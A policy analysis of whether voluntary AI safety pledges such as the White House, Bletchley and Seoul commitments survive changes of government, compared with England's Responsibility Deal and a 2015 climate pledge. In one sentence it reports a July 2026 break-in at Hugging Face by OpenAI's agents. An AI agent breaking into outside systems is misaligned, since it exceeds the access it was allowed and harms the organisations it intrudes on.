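| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies are also due to deliver roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of December, and will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Faisal adds that audits have no completion date. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

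In the statement as CNA quotes it, the companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to the minimum standards. The words "will aim" apply only to the board meeting, though Faisal uses them for all the measures. "Agreed" and "committed" are firmer terms, and with dates attached they will make a failure easier to identify than the 2023 text did.

### What the next president will inherit

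Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the quoted text does not tie the companies' promise to that date or to his presidency. The word "regardless" also makes it hard for a signatory to argue that it was only waiting for the government to act. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and if he was right, the obligation does not depend on his staying in office to enforce it.

Trump's signature could still cause difficulty. A future company lawyer might call the accord a personal arrangement between Trump and six executives, all of whom may have left their posts by then. The text partly counters this argument, because the executives wrote that "each of our companies" is committed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and returned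 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The White House counted Nvidia as a signatory on 3 December, but Huang was back in charge by then, so this does not show whether the company's commitment would have survived his departure.

The same White House list named SpaceX where the September reports had named xAI. Musk runs both companies, and the White House treated the name change as unimportant. If a company were sold to a different owner, it would be harder to say whether its commitment still applied, because the quoted text has no provision for successors.

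Government supervision is the part of the accord most likely to end with the administration. The deadlines come from a White House statement and the task force exists at Trump's discretion, so his successor could abandon both without cancelling anything the companies promised. No working agency is a party to the accord, whereas CAISI is a party to the testing agreements. But if the companies carry out the four layers, there will be auditors with contracts and directors with assigned duties, and a new president's lack of interest would not remove them. Shareholders in Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company can see which committees their boards have, so those companies could not easily dissolve a committee in secret. They could let the audits become superficial without outsiders noticing, because they don't have to publish them.

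Congress may act first. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and, according to Lau and colleagues, have promised to investigate AI companies. From January 2027, their committee chairs can ask each signatory to testify under oath about whether it has hired an auditor and still accepts the 2023 commitments.

The next president may also broker a pledge. If a later White House text replaces an earlier one merely because it is later and concerns AI safety, that president could end the accord by announcing a shorter pledge, perhaps one that covers watermarks but not audits. A company that uses this argument to escape the 2023 commitments would be conceding that its promise to Trump could be replaced just as easily.

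## The Bletchley and Seoul pledges after the 2024 British election

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, and the next day he called a general election. Labour won it on 4 July. The companies' main deadline, for publishing their safety frameworks, fell in February 2025, seven months after Sunak left office. Trump's White House mostly ignored the pledges Biden had arranged, but Labour ministers adopted Sunak's and told Parliament that they expected the companies to keep them. Britain therefore shows how much a new government strengthens a pledge by adopting it.

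### Labour's plan to put the pledges into law

Labour campaigned on going further than Sunak, with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said during the campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, TIME reported a year later. In November 2024, he told a Financial Times conference that a coming bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding.

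Kyle planned to make the pledges binding, so he must have thought they still stood. His bill would have superseded them only once Parliament passed it, and he was relying on them until then.

Sunak's ministers had also accepted that law might replace voluntary measures, though they attached more conditions. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes them as saying they would legislate if existing measures became inadequate, if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The two parties differed over when to legislate, but neither position implies that an election would release the companies from their pledges in the meantime.

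The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also planned for the handover, addressing its last report before the election to "whoever is in Government" afterwards, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused to let UK AISI test its models and to publish the company's justification. The MPs wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. The word "reported" was prudent because the published statement contains no promise of access.

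Labour did not introduce its bill. By February 2025, according to TIME, news reports said the government had delayed its plans in order to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

### February 2025

That month the new government made several decisions that affected its predecessor's pledges. On 7 February it added the four late signatories to the Seoul list. Four days later, at the Paris summit, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement, which France, China, India and dozens of others had accepted. British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

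A government could reject the Paris statement and still hold companies to the deadline set in Seoul. The statement was a declaration by governments and contained no company promises. The Seoul text mentions the French summit only as the date by which frameworks were due. The refusal could still look like a retreat from Seoul, since both summits belonged to the series that Sunak had started.

On 14 February Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. This fits the Seoul commitments well enough, because their thresholds concern severe risks, but it fits the Bletchley statement less well. Under the UK government's text of that statement, the tests should also cover capabilities that "may result in significant societal harms". Labour kept the institute Sunak had founded but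 narrowed what Britain would contribute to the testing, much as Trump's commerce secretary did with CAISI four months later.

The website labels that mark pages as the Sunak government's are a poor guide to which pledges Labour adopted. The label appears on the Bletchley statement, the Seoul press release and the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an agreement between governments that acknowledges the Bletchley statement on testing. The UK government's page for the Seoul commitments has no such label. The difference may come from the type of document, since the labelled pages are policy papers and a press release, while officials filed the commitments under "guidance". The missing label therefore may not mean that only the commitments are still current. The four new names are better evidence of what Labour intended.

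### Which companies published a framework

The Seoul promise that is easiest for outsiders to check is to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had each published one. Google DeepMind had updated its existing framework, and OpenAI had reported on its progress. METR's December 2025 count of twelve companies also includes Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia.

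| First published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Around the Paris summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 5 |
| By December 2025 | Cohere, Nvidia | 2 |
| Not in METR's count | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 8 |

At least ten of the twenty signatories therefore met the deadline, and at least twelve had a framework by the end of 2025. The five that published around the Paris summit are the most informative, because they published close to the date set in the pledge, after the government that negotiated it had left office and when its successor's bill was already delayed. Some of them may have wanted good publicity at the summit, but they were expected to bring a framework because of the pledge.

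The eight missing companies include all three Chinese signatories, whose participation the UK government had highlighted when it announced the commitments. Zhipu's chief executive had called it "imperative" to put robust safety measures first. A missing company may have published something that METR did not count as a framework. It could also argue that it builds no frontier model, which the text defines as one that can match or exceed the most advanced. That would excuse it from the testing commitments, but failing to publish a framework is harder to justify, because each company promised by name to publish one by a set date.

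If these eight simply failed to publish, they broke a pledge that was still in force. None appears to have publicly withdrawn from it, and no minister appears to have publicly asked any of them where its framework was.

In AGORA's copy of the text, companies can revise the "approaches" in their frameworks to meeting three outcomes: managing risk, being accountable for it and being transparent about it. A company can therefore move a threshold or replace one safeguard with another. But the outcomes are fixed, so the clause would be difficult to read as permission to have no thresholds.

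Anthropic still presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as a response to the Seoul commitments. The July 2026 version of its transparency page lists those commitments beside five groups of practices, from identifying risks to publishing reports on its models. By then, two years after Labour's victory, Anthropic no longer needed the pledge as a reason to have a framework, because California had required one since January.

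### The memoranda with three companies

Labour also signed its own memoranda of understanding with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, with OpenAI in July 2025 and with Google DeepMind that December. They are non-binding plans to cooperate on matters such as research with UK AISI and the use of AI in public services.

There is little support for the argument that a company's memorandum, as the current government's version of the relationship, has replaced what the company promised under Sunak. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, so a two-party memorandum with OpenAI could not alter what Samsung or Mistral had promised. A company can also cooperate on public services and still publish a risk threshold.

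After signing the first memorandum, the British government and Anthropic both acted as though the Seoul promise still applied. Five months after the signing, a British minister told Parliament that she expected "all signatories" to stand by their agreements, and made no exception for Anthropic. Anthropic's 2026 page cites Seoul repeatedly and does not mention the memorandum. There is less evidence of this kind for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed their memorandums later, but nothing suggests that either company treats its memorandum as a substitute for the Seoul promise.

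### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most serious test of the Seoul commitments under Labour concerned a model that Google released in March 2025 without a safety report. Developers usually publish this report as a *model card* or *system card*, which describes how they built and tested the model. Outsiders depend on it to learn whether the company looked for dangerous abilities and what it found.

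| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", with no model card |
| 3 April | A Google director tells TechCrunch that the card will follow the full launch |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after release |
| 28 April | Google expands it to 17 pages, with results of specific evaluations |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
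| 2 and 7 July | A minister answers three parliamentary questions about the Seoul commitments |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish an open letter, and Google replies |

Google's first explanation was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the company had already run safety tests and was releasing the model in a limited way to collect feedback. Yet days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME. In April the company also did not answer Fortune's (2025) questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

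The document of 28 April addressed part of the criticism. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but none that were dangerous yet. It said "third-party external testers" had taken part but did not name them.

In August the campaign group PauseAI UK published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. News reports counted 60 signatories, and the published list has 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, from more than ten parties. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked for three things:

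1. A definition of "deployment" under which a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. A timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
3. A clear statement, for each model, of which government agencies and independent bodies tested it and when.

### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

The accusation about testing is weaker than it sounds in the letter. The signatories wrote that Google had committed to safety tests "before deploying" a model, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate, but these phrases come from different sentences of the Seoul text. In the first, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Under the second, risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". A company that had tested its own model before release and had no outside results to consider could plausibly claim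 that it complied with both.

The accusation about disclosure is stronger. Under paragraph VIII, each company promises to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of its models. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, but then it has to say so. Google did not say in April whether UK AISI had tested the model, nor did it say so in the expanded model card. It told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with UK AISI and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that UK AISI had received the model only after the public release.

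Google was late by any ordinary reading of paragraph VIII. People had been using the model for five months when the company gave the details to a journalist in August, after earlier questions had gone unanswered. Google's best defence is that the paragraph sets no deadline, so a strict reader could deny that it broke the letter of the text. But a promise of transparency loses most of its value if the company may keep it whenever it likes.

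Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so Google could reasonably have given a rough early version to a few testers without a report. That argument no longer applied once Google invited every user of its free service to try the model.

Almost fourteen months after Sunak lost office, and under considerable pressure, Google still claimed to be keeping its Seoul promise. Its spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Google did not deny that the promise still applied, though a company with a weak defence on the facts has every reason to do so.

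Claiming compliance is easier than withdrawing, so a spokesperson's sentence should not carry too much weight. But Google had shown that year that it was willing to withdraw a pledge openly. Wildeford notes that it removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Google could have ended its Seoul commitments the same way if it had wanted to.

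Neither the parliamentarians nor Google, in its published replies, mentioned the change of government. Critics accused other companies too, and the companies' published answers concern what the pledge covers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, and xAI had published nothing on Grok 4 by the time of the letter. None of these companies is reported to have argued that its promise ended with Sunak's government.

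Critics in America also invoked the 2023 White House commitments against Google. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, did so in the April article, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. He evidently thought the commitments still applied under Trump.

### What ministers said

MPs had raised the matter with the government before the letter appeared. On 24 June 2025, one asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied in *Google* (2025), "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their frameworks into practice.

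An MP next asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark gave the same answer, word for word. She welcomed Google's latest framework, which prioritised the risk of deception by AI models, and its plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), but did not say whether Google had complied. Asked the same day how the government would ensure that all the companies kept their promises, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, again replied that the government expected them to.

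In these answers, given a year after the election, a Labour minister described promises obtained by a Conservative government as agreements that the companies had to stand by. She used the present tense and excluded no company. No official in Trump's administration is known to have given a comparable answer about the 2023 White House commitments.

They also show how little adoption may achieve. The Seoul text assigns nobody to rule on a complaint, and Clark did not take on that role, so MPs had a minister to question but got no finding. UK AISI must have known when it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public learned this from Google, seven weeks after Clark's last answer.

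Her reticence is easier to understand given what the government had to lose. UK AISI depends on companies to lend it their models. After a public finding against Google, the institute might have lost some of its access, and no law would have let ministers demand it back. The government's claim to receive confidential details as a "home government" was also awkward, since Google's headquarters are in California and DeepMind's are in London. The commitments list only Google, but the press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind". Paragraph VIII avoids this difficulty because under it companies promise the public an explanation about outside involvement, wherever they are based.

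### Access to unreleased models

The Bletchley understanding about testing has survived more as a practice than as a pledge. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI tested models before and after release, in "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). It had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Narayan did not describe the testing as an obligation on the companies.

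Google appears to have given earlier access to its next major model. In January 2026 an MP said that Google had shared Gemini 3 with UK AISI before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test. The MPs' committee had asked in 2024 for the names of companies that refused access, so the new government did not follow the advice it was given on this point.

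Confidentiality makes the Bletchley understanding almost impossible to monitor. If Meta stopped sharing its models, people outside the company and the government might not find out. The argument for confidentiality is that a company might volunteer less if ministers reported every delay.

The clearest interruption came when the Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October 2026 that UK AISI had resumed testing advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During the block, an American company might have been willing to honour its Bletchley pledge but unable to give UK AISI access to its model.

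The Bletchley statement had left room for a foreign government to interrupt testing. It gives governments a role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". For most of the leading models, that gives the American government the primary role. The British election of 2024 did not noticeably disturb the testing, but a decision by a foreign administration stopped it for a time. The companies' promises remained in force during the block, and testing resumed once they were able to keep them again.

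### The state of the law in late 2026

More than two years after the manifesto, Parliament had passed no law to replace the Seoul commitments, and ministers had shifted their emphasis to regulating AI where people use it. When an MP asked in April 2026 about compulsory safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan (2026), in another *Artificial Intelligence* answer, replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should face regulation "at the point of use". A hospital's regulator, for example, would deal with AI in the hospital. This approach leaves room for the separate rules Labour had promised for the few most powerful models, but does not include them.

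Westminster Brief records that in May he told the Commons that, to ensure responsible development, the government was building expertise in UK AISI, encouraging an industry that checks AI systems, and regulating at the point of use. He did not include the Seoul commitments among these measures.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July revived the question. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then a minister attending cabinet. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still believed that "current voluntary commitments" were sufficient or was considering additional legal requirements, and requested an answer by 18 September. Her wording implies that the commitments were still in force and that she doubted they were enough.

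Ministers had not settled the matter a month later. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say when he would consider it necessary.

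One passage of the speech closely resembles the Seoul text. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Narayan telling developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Seoul companies had already committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. In the quoted passage, Narayan presented the idea as his own appeal. He could have reminded the companies of their commitment, which is easier to forget when a minister leaves it out.

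Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, told ITPro that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the proposed incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that AI systems had attacked.

The government soon partly answered her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported on 24 October that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

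If Parliament passes the clause, it will mainly affect the Bletchley understanding. A power to test models would replace an arrangement that depends on the companies' goodwill, although Britain might struggle to use that power against a Californian developer whose own government objected. The Seoul commitments also cover publishing thresholds and explaining who has examined a company's models, and a company could submit to every British inspection without doing either. As Smith describes the clause, it would not replace those promises, and neither British pledge has a duration clause that could end all its commitments because a law had covered some of them.

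### South Korea

South Korea, which brokered the Seoul commitments with Britain, also changed government. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-chaired the Seoul summit with Sunak, lost office after declaring martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposing party succeeded him in June 2025.

Lee's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the commitments. Its main work on AI safety has been to carry out a law it inherited, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. The Act requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, which overlaps with the first Seoul outcome, on managing risk. It overlaps less with the promises to publish thresholds and explain the role of outsiders, so it is at most a partial replacement for the commitments,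 and only where Korean law applies.

The South Korean government's silence is weak evidence that the pledge has lapsed. Yoon's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said in 2024 that he expected companies to carry out effective safety measures throughout the life of their systems. Clark expressed much the same expectation for Britain a year later. If one of the two governments that brokered a pledge affirms it and the other says nothing, a company can hardly claim that both have abandoned it.

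South Korea has a particular role as the home government of Naver and Samsung, because the text says those companies should consult it on their thresholds where appropriate. Naver published its framework in 2024. Samsung does not appear in METR's count, and the South Korean government is best placed to ask the company why.

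## Health and climate pledges after earlier changes of government

It is too early to know how the AI pledges will end, but two older brokered pledges have run long enough to show an outcome. In England, companies promised under a Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition to help people eat better, drink less and exercise more, and the coalition left office in 2015. In the United States, companies promised action on climate change at the request of Barack Obama's White House, and Donald Trump succeeded Obama in 2017. The same four questions apply to both: whether the new government said anything about the pledge, whether the companies did, whether they kept reporting on it, and whether they changed what they did.

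### How the Responsibility Deal worked

The Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, argued that partnership with business would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, recount. Charities and public bodies could join too, but most partners were businesses. Joining involved four steps:

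1. The organisation accepted five core commitments, such as to "foster a culture of responsible drinking".
2. It chose from about forty pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work.
3. It gave the department a delivery plan, explaining how it would carry out each pledge.
4. It reported its progress every spring, and the department was supposed to publish the reports online.

Some pledges were precise. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* reproduces one in which drinks companies promised that by December 2013 over 80% of products on the shelf would carry the alcohol content in units, official health guidance and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. But the core commitments had no numbers or dates, so a company could hardly fail to meet them.

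Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal, and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, took part in the early talks on alcohol and then refused to sign. They objected to the industry's conflicts of interest and to weak policies, and said it was unclear what would happen to a company that did not keep its pledges.

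### What the evaluation found

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) independently evaluated the Deal between 2012 and 2015, whereas the White House commitments had no monitor. The Department of Health's research programme paid for the evaluation, but the department had no role in its design or interpretation, according to LSHTM's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response to alcohol*.

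The researchers examined whether the promised actions were likely to improve health and whether companies would have taken them anyway. They reviewed earlier studies of each type of action to assess the likely health effects. They then read the delivery plans and judged how far each planned action resulted from the Deal, which they called *additionality*. *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) explains the method with invented examples. A plan to raise the vegetable content of dishes by 10% by a set date would count as a result of the Deal, but a company would get no credit for writing "We have been reducing calories in our products for years".

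Two researchers rated each plan separately, and a third joined when they disagreed. They took the plans at face value, which favoured the companies because a firm could present an old project as new. Even so, they credited the Deal with only a small share of the actions.

| Area | Examples of what partners promised | Share of actions the Deal may have brought about |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Less salt and saturated fat, calories on menus | 26% |
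| Physical activity | Active travel, exercise at work | 15% |
| Alcohol | Health labels, fewer units of alcohol on sale | 11% |
| Health at work | Healthier canteens, help to stop smoking | 7% |

The researchers judged that 37% of the food actions were clearly under way already and another 37% possibly were. Crediting the Deal with all the doubtful cases would raise its share from 26% to 63%, but the interviews support the lower figure. A business representative told the researchers that with such a long list of pledges, "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

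The pledged actions were not especially promising either. Most of the pledges relied on giving people information, which earlier studies had found to have little effect on what they eat or drink. The food pledges left out the measures best supported by evidence, such as higher prices and limits on marketing. Some of the other pledges could have worked if companies had carried them out in full, but the progress reports were too patchy to show whether they had.

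Ministers preferred to cite results. Drinks companies had promised to remove a billion units of alcohol (a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol) from the market by the end of 2015, and an official report estimated that they had removed 1.3 billion two years early. In a House of Lords debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Rennard replied that this was only about 2% of consumption, and the health minister, Lord Prior, said that drinking had been falling slightly since about 2005 (Parallel Parliament, 2015). So the companies may well have met their target without the pledge having much effect on them or on drinkers.

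### The Deal after the 2015 election

In May 2015 the Conservatives won a majority and governed without the Liberal Democrats. David Cameron remained prime minister, and a Conservative health secretary had created the Deal, so the new government was at least as likely as any other to keep its predecessor's pledge going.

It let the Deal run down instead. The decline had begun before the election, since the alcohol network last met in November 2014. In July 2015 an MP asked whether the Deal would be part of the government's plans on obesity. The minister, Jane Ellison, replied that "the challenge to industry remains" and promised a childhood obesity strategy, but did not answer the question (Parallel Parliament, *Obesity*, 2015). By September ministers were describing the alcohol pledges as promises companies had made "under the previous Government" (Parallel Parliament, *Alcoholic Drinks*,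 2015).

That December Lord Prior told the Lords that the government was reviewing the whole Deal and remained "committed to its principles". When pressed to abandon it, he said he would wait for the LSHTM review, due in 2016. The LSHTM team had already published unfavourable findings on alcohol, food and physical activity. Within days the Daily Mail reported that ministers had shelved the scheme and that its committees had not met for at least eight months. Susan Jebb, the Oxford nutrition scientist who chaired it, told the paper that it had not been "scrapped" but was "on pause", according to a copy of the article in The Low Carb Diabetic's *Shelved* (2015).

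On 11 March 2016 the department told partners that they did not have to submit their annual updates that year, according to a written answer by Lord Prior reprinted in UKPOL's *Baroness Hayter of Kentish Town* (2016). He added that the department had not separately analysed the reports it already had, and that none of the networks planned to meet. But he said the government "expects that all partners will want to continue to work towards the commitments".

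Lord Prior's sentence closely resembles what Feryal Clark told MPs about the Seoul commitments in 2025, though her wording was firmer. She expected companies to "stand by" their agreements, while he expected only that they would "want to" continue. But Lord Prior affirmed the promises just after his department had stopped checking them, so a minister's statement that a pledge stands is weak evidence that anyone in government is overseeing it. For the Seoul commitments, UK AISI's continuing discussions with developers are better evidence than Clark's statement.

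No minister appears to have formally ended the Deal. Two years later, under another prime minister, the government was still "considering how best to work with partners to build on the foundations", as quoted in *Government response to 2017 House of Lords licensing committee report* (Morris, 2017). Morris, who directed the Alcohol Academy, described the Deal as "no longer official policy". A later review of such partnerships, *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, dates it from 2011 to 2015. Writers have had to infer an end date from the lack of activity.

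The number of listed partners fell only from 781 in April 2015 to 776 in May 2017, though partners did not have to do anything to stay on the list, which nobody maintained. After the election the Food and Drink Federation, a trade body, said it wanted the scheme "renewed", and unnamed sources told the Sunday Times that the industry was still working on its pledges, according to Foodservice Footprint's *RIP Responsibility Deal?*. Andrew Opie of the British Retail Consortium defended the Deal's record to the Daily Mail but conceded that "we need mandated targets".

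It is much harder to establish whether companies behaved differently after 2015. The evaluation's research ended that year and the department waived the next round of reports, so the two main sources of evidence stopped at about the time they were needed. A company could have dropped its salt pledge in 2017 without outsiders noticing.

The Deal lapsed as a government programme, but its individual promises are harder to classify. The labelling pledge had a deadline of December 2013, and the department considered it met, although independent testers found all three elements correct on only 79.3% of labels. The promise to remove a billion units of alcohol also had an end date. Promises about healthier workplaces had none, so a company that never withdrew is arguably still committed to them. The chancellor announced a tax on sugary drinks five days after the department's March 2016 message, and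 it began in 2018. The tax took over part of what the calorie pledge was meant to do, but it did not cover salt, alcohol labels or canteens.

### A joint climate pledge and 154 sets of targets

On 27 July 2015, Obama's White House launched the American Business Act on Climate Pledge, which was not legislation despite its name. Three of the thirteen companies that signed first, Microsoft, Google and Apple, later made the White House AI commitments too. The other ten were Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Cargill, Walmart, UPS, General Motors, Alcoa and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, according to IISD (2015), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

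The White House counted 81 signatories that October. By 30 November, when the Paris climate conference opened, there were 154. Together they employed nearly 11 million people and operated in all fifty states (White House (2015)).

The companies were making two kinds of promise. Together, they declared their support for action on climate change and for "the conclusion of a climate change agreement in Paris". Separately, each announced its own goals. Eos' *Leading Companies Take White House Climate Pledge* reports that the first thirteen committed to at least $140 billion in new low-carbon investment and more than 1,600 megawatts of new renewable energy. The wider group's goals, as EnergyTrend's *154 Companies Back the American Business Act on Climate Pledge* (2015) lists them, included:

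- cutting emissions by as much as 50%
- cutting water use by as much as 80%
- sending no waste to landfill
- buying only renewable energy
- ending net deforestation in supply chains

No single company had promised everything on the list, and "as much as" means that 50% and 80% were the most ambitious figures.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, less than five months after the launch and more than a year before Trump took office. The companies had asked for an agreement, so this part of the pledge had achieved its purpose rather than lapsed or been superseded. The rest of the joint text expressed general support for climate action and was too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken it. The change of president could still affect the individual targets, many of which ran to 2020 or beyond.

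### "We Are Still In"

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement's rules, the country could not give formal notice until November 2019, and it left a year later. It rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021, and Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025. These decisions concerned the federal government's obligations to other countries. No company was a party to the agreement, so leaving it could not cancel a promise by Walmart or UPS about its own emissions. Trump's first administration is not known to have told the companies that signed climate pledges in 2015 that their targets had ended, or to have asked any of them about progress.

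On 5 June 2017, more than 1,200 governors, mayors, universities, businesses and investors published the "We Are Still In" declaration, promising to "continue to support climate action to meet the Paris Agreement". About 900 of them were businesses and investors, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. But none of these three companies affirmed its White House AI commitments when FedScoop asked before Trump's second inauguration.

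Part of the explanation may be that on climate, companies had a specific decision to oppose. Trump had announced that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, newspapers covered it for days, and customers and employees wanted to know where executives stood. Trump's AI orders of January 2025 did not mention the companies' pledges, so a company that said nothing was not visibly giving in. Its silence on AI is therefore weaker evidence that it had changed its mind than silence on climate would have been in June 2017.

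However, "We Are Still In" did not renew the 2015 pledge. It had a different and much longer list of signatories, no White House backing, and no company targets in its text. The declaration is good evidence that many companies did not think a president could withdraw their support for the Paris goals on their behalf. It does not show what they did afterwards, and whether a company signed does not show whether it met its own emissions goal.

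### Whether companies kept their climate targets

Reporting survived better than in England because it had never depended on the White House. Many large companies already sent emissions data every year to CDP, a non-profit that collects it for investors, and they kept doing so under Trump. In July 2017 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and Jerry Brown, the governor of California, started America's Pledge, a project to estimate the combined effect of state, city and business action on national emissions. It did not check whether each company had kept its 2015 promise.

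No study comparable to the LSHTM evaluation seems to have covered all 154 companies, so the evidence is mostly announcements by individual companies. Google reported that in 2017 it bought enough renewable energy to match its entire electricity use. Apple announced in April 2018 that renewable energy powered all its own facilities. But in 2019 Cargill acknowledged that the food industry would miss its target of ending deforestation in supply chains by 2020.

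These examples show that at least some companies kept working towards climate goals under a president who opposed the Paris Agreement. They don't show what share of the 154 companies met their targets, and they probably make the record look better than it was, since companies advertise the goals they reach. The pledge may also have had little effect on Google's and Apple's purchases, because wind and solar power became much cheaper over the same period and both companies had been buying it before 2015.

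Even a careful auditor would find it hard to check whether some signatories kept their pledges. Alcoa, for example, split in two in November 2016. The company that had signed the pledge renamed itself Arconic, while a new company took over the aluminium smelters and the Alcoa name. An auditor could apply the old Alcoa's emissions target to Arconic, as the same legal entity, or to the smelters under their new owner, and would reach a different conclusion in each case about whether the target had been met.

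### How far the comparison holds for AI

The government was the main audience for companies' reports under the Responsibility Deal, and the companies stopped reporting when the government stopped asking. The climate signatories had other audiences and kept reporting without the federal government. The AI companies are somewhere in between. Business customers care whether a model leaks their data, and insurers and investors may come to care about dangerous failures. Few buyers ask a developer how much it pays outsiders for finding flaws, or whether it still studies risks to society. On this evidence, the White House commitments on paying outsiders and studying societal risks are the most likely to fade without much notice.

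The climate targets were also easier to measure. An outsider can compare a company's metered electricity use with the figure it promised. Most of the eight AI commitments have no equivalent measure. A company can "prioritise" research on societal risks with two employees or two hundred. Even when a developer reports testing a model, outsiders cannot easily tell how hard the testers tried. An AI company could therefore do much less than it did in 2023 without clearly breaking its word, which was much harder for a company that had promised to halve its emissions.

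In both cases, it is unclear how much the companies would have done without a pledge, and the same is true of the AI commitments. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to red-team its models. A researcher using the LSHTM method would classify that promise as already under way. Applying the same test to all sixteen companies, using documents from before July 2023, would show which commitments required anything new, and therefore where to look for effects of a change of government.

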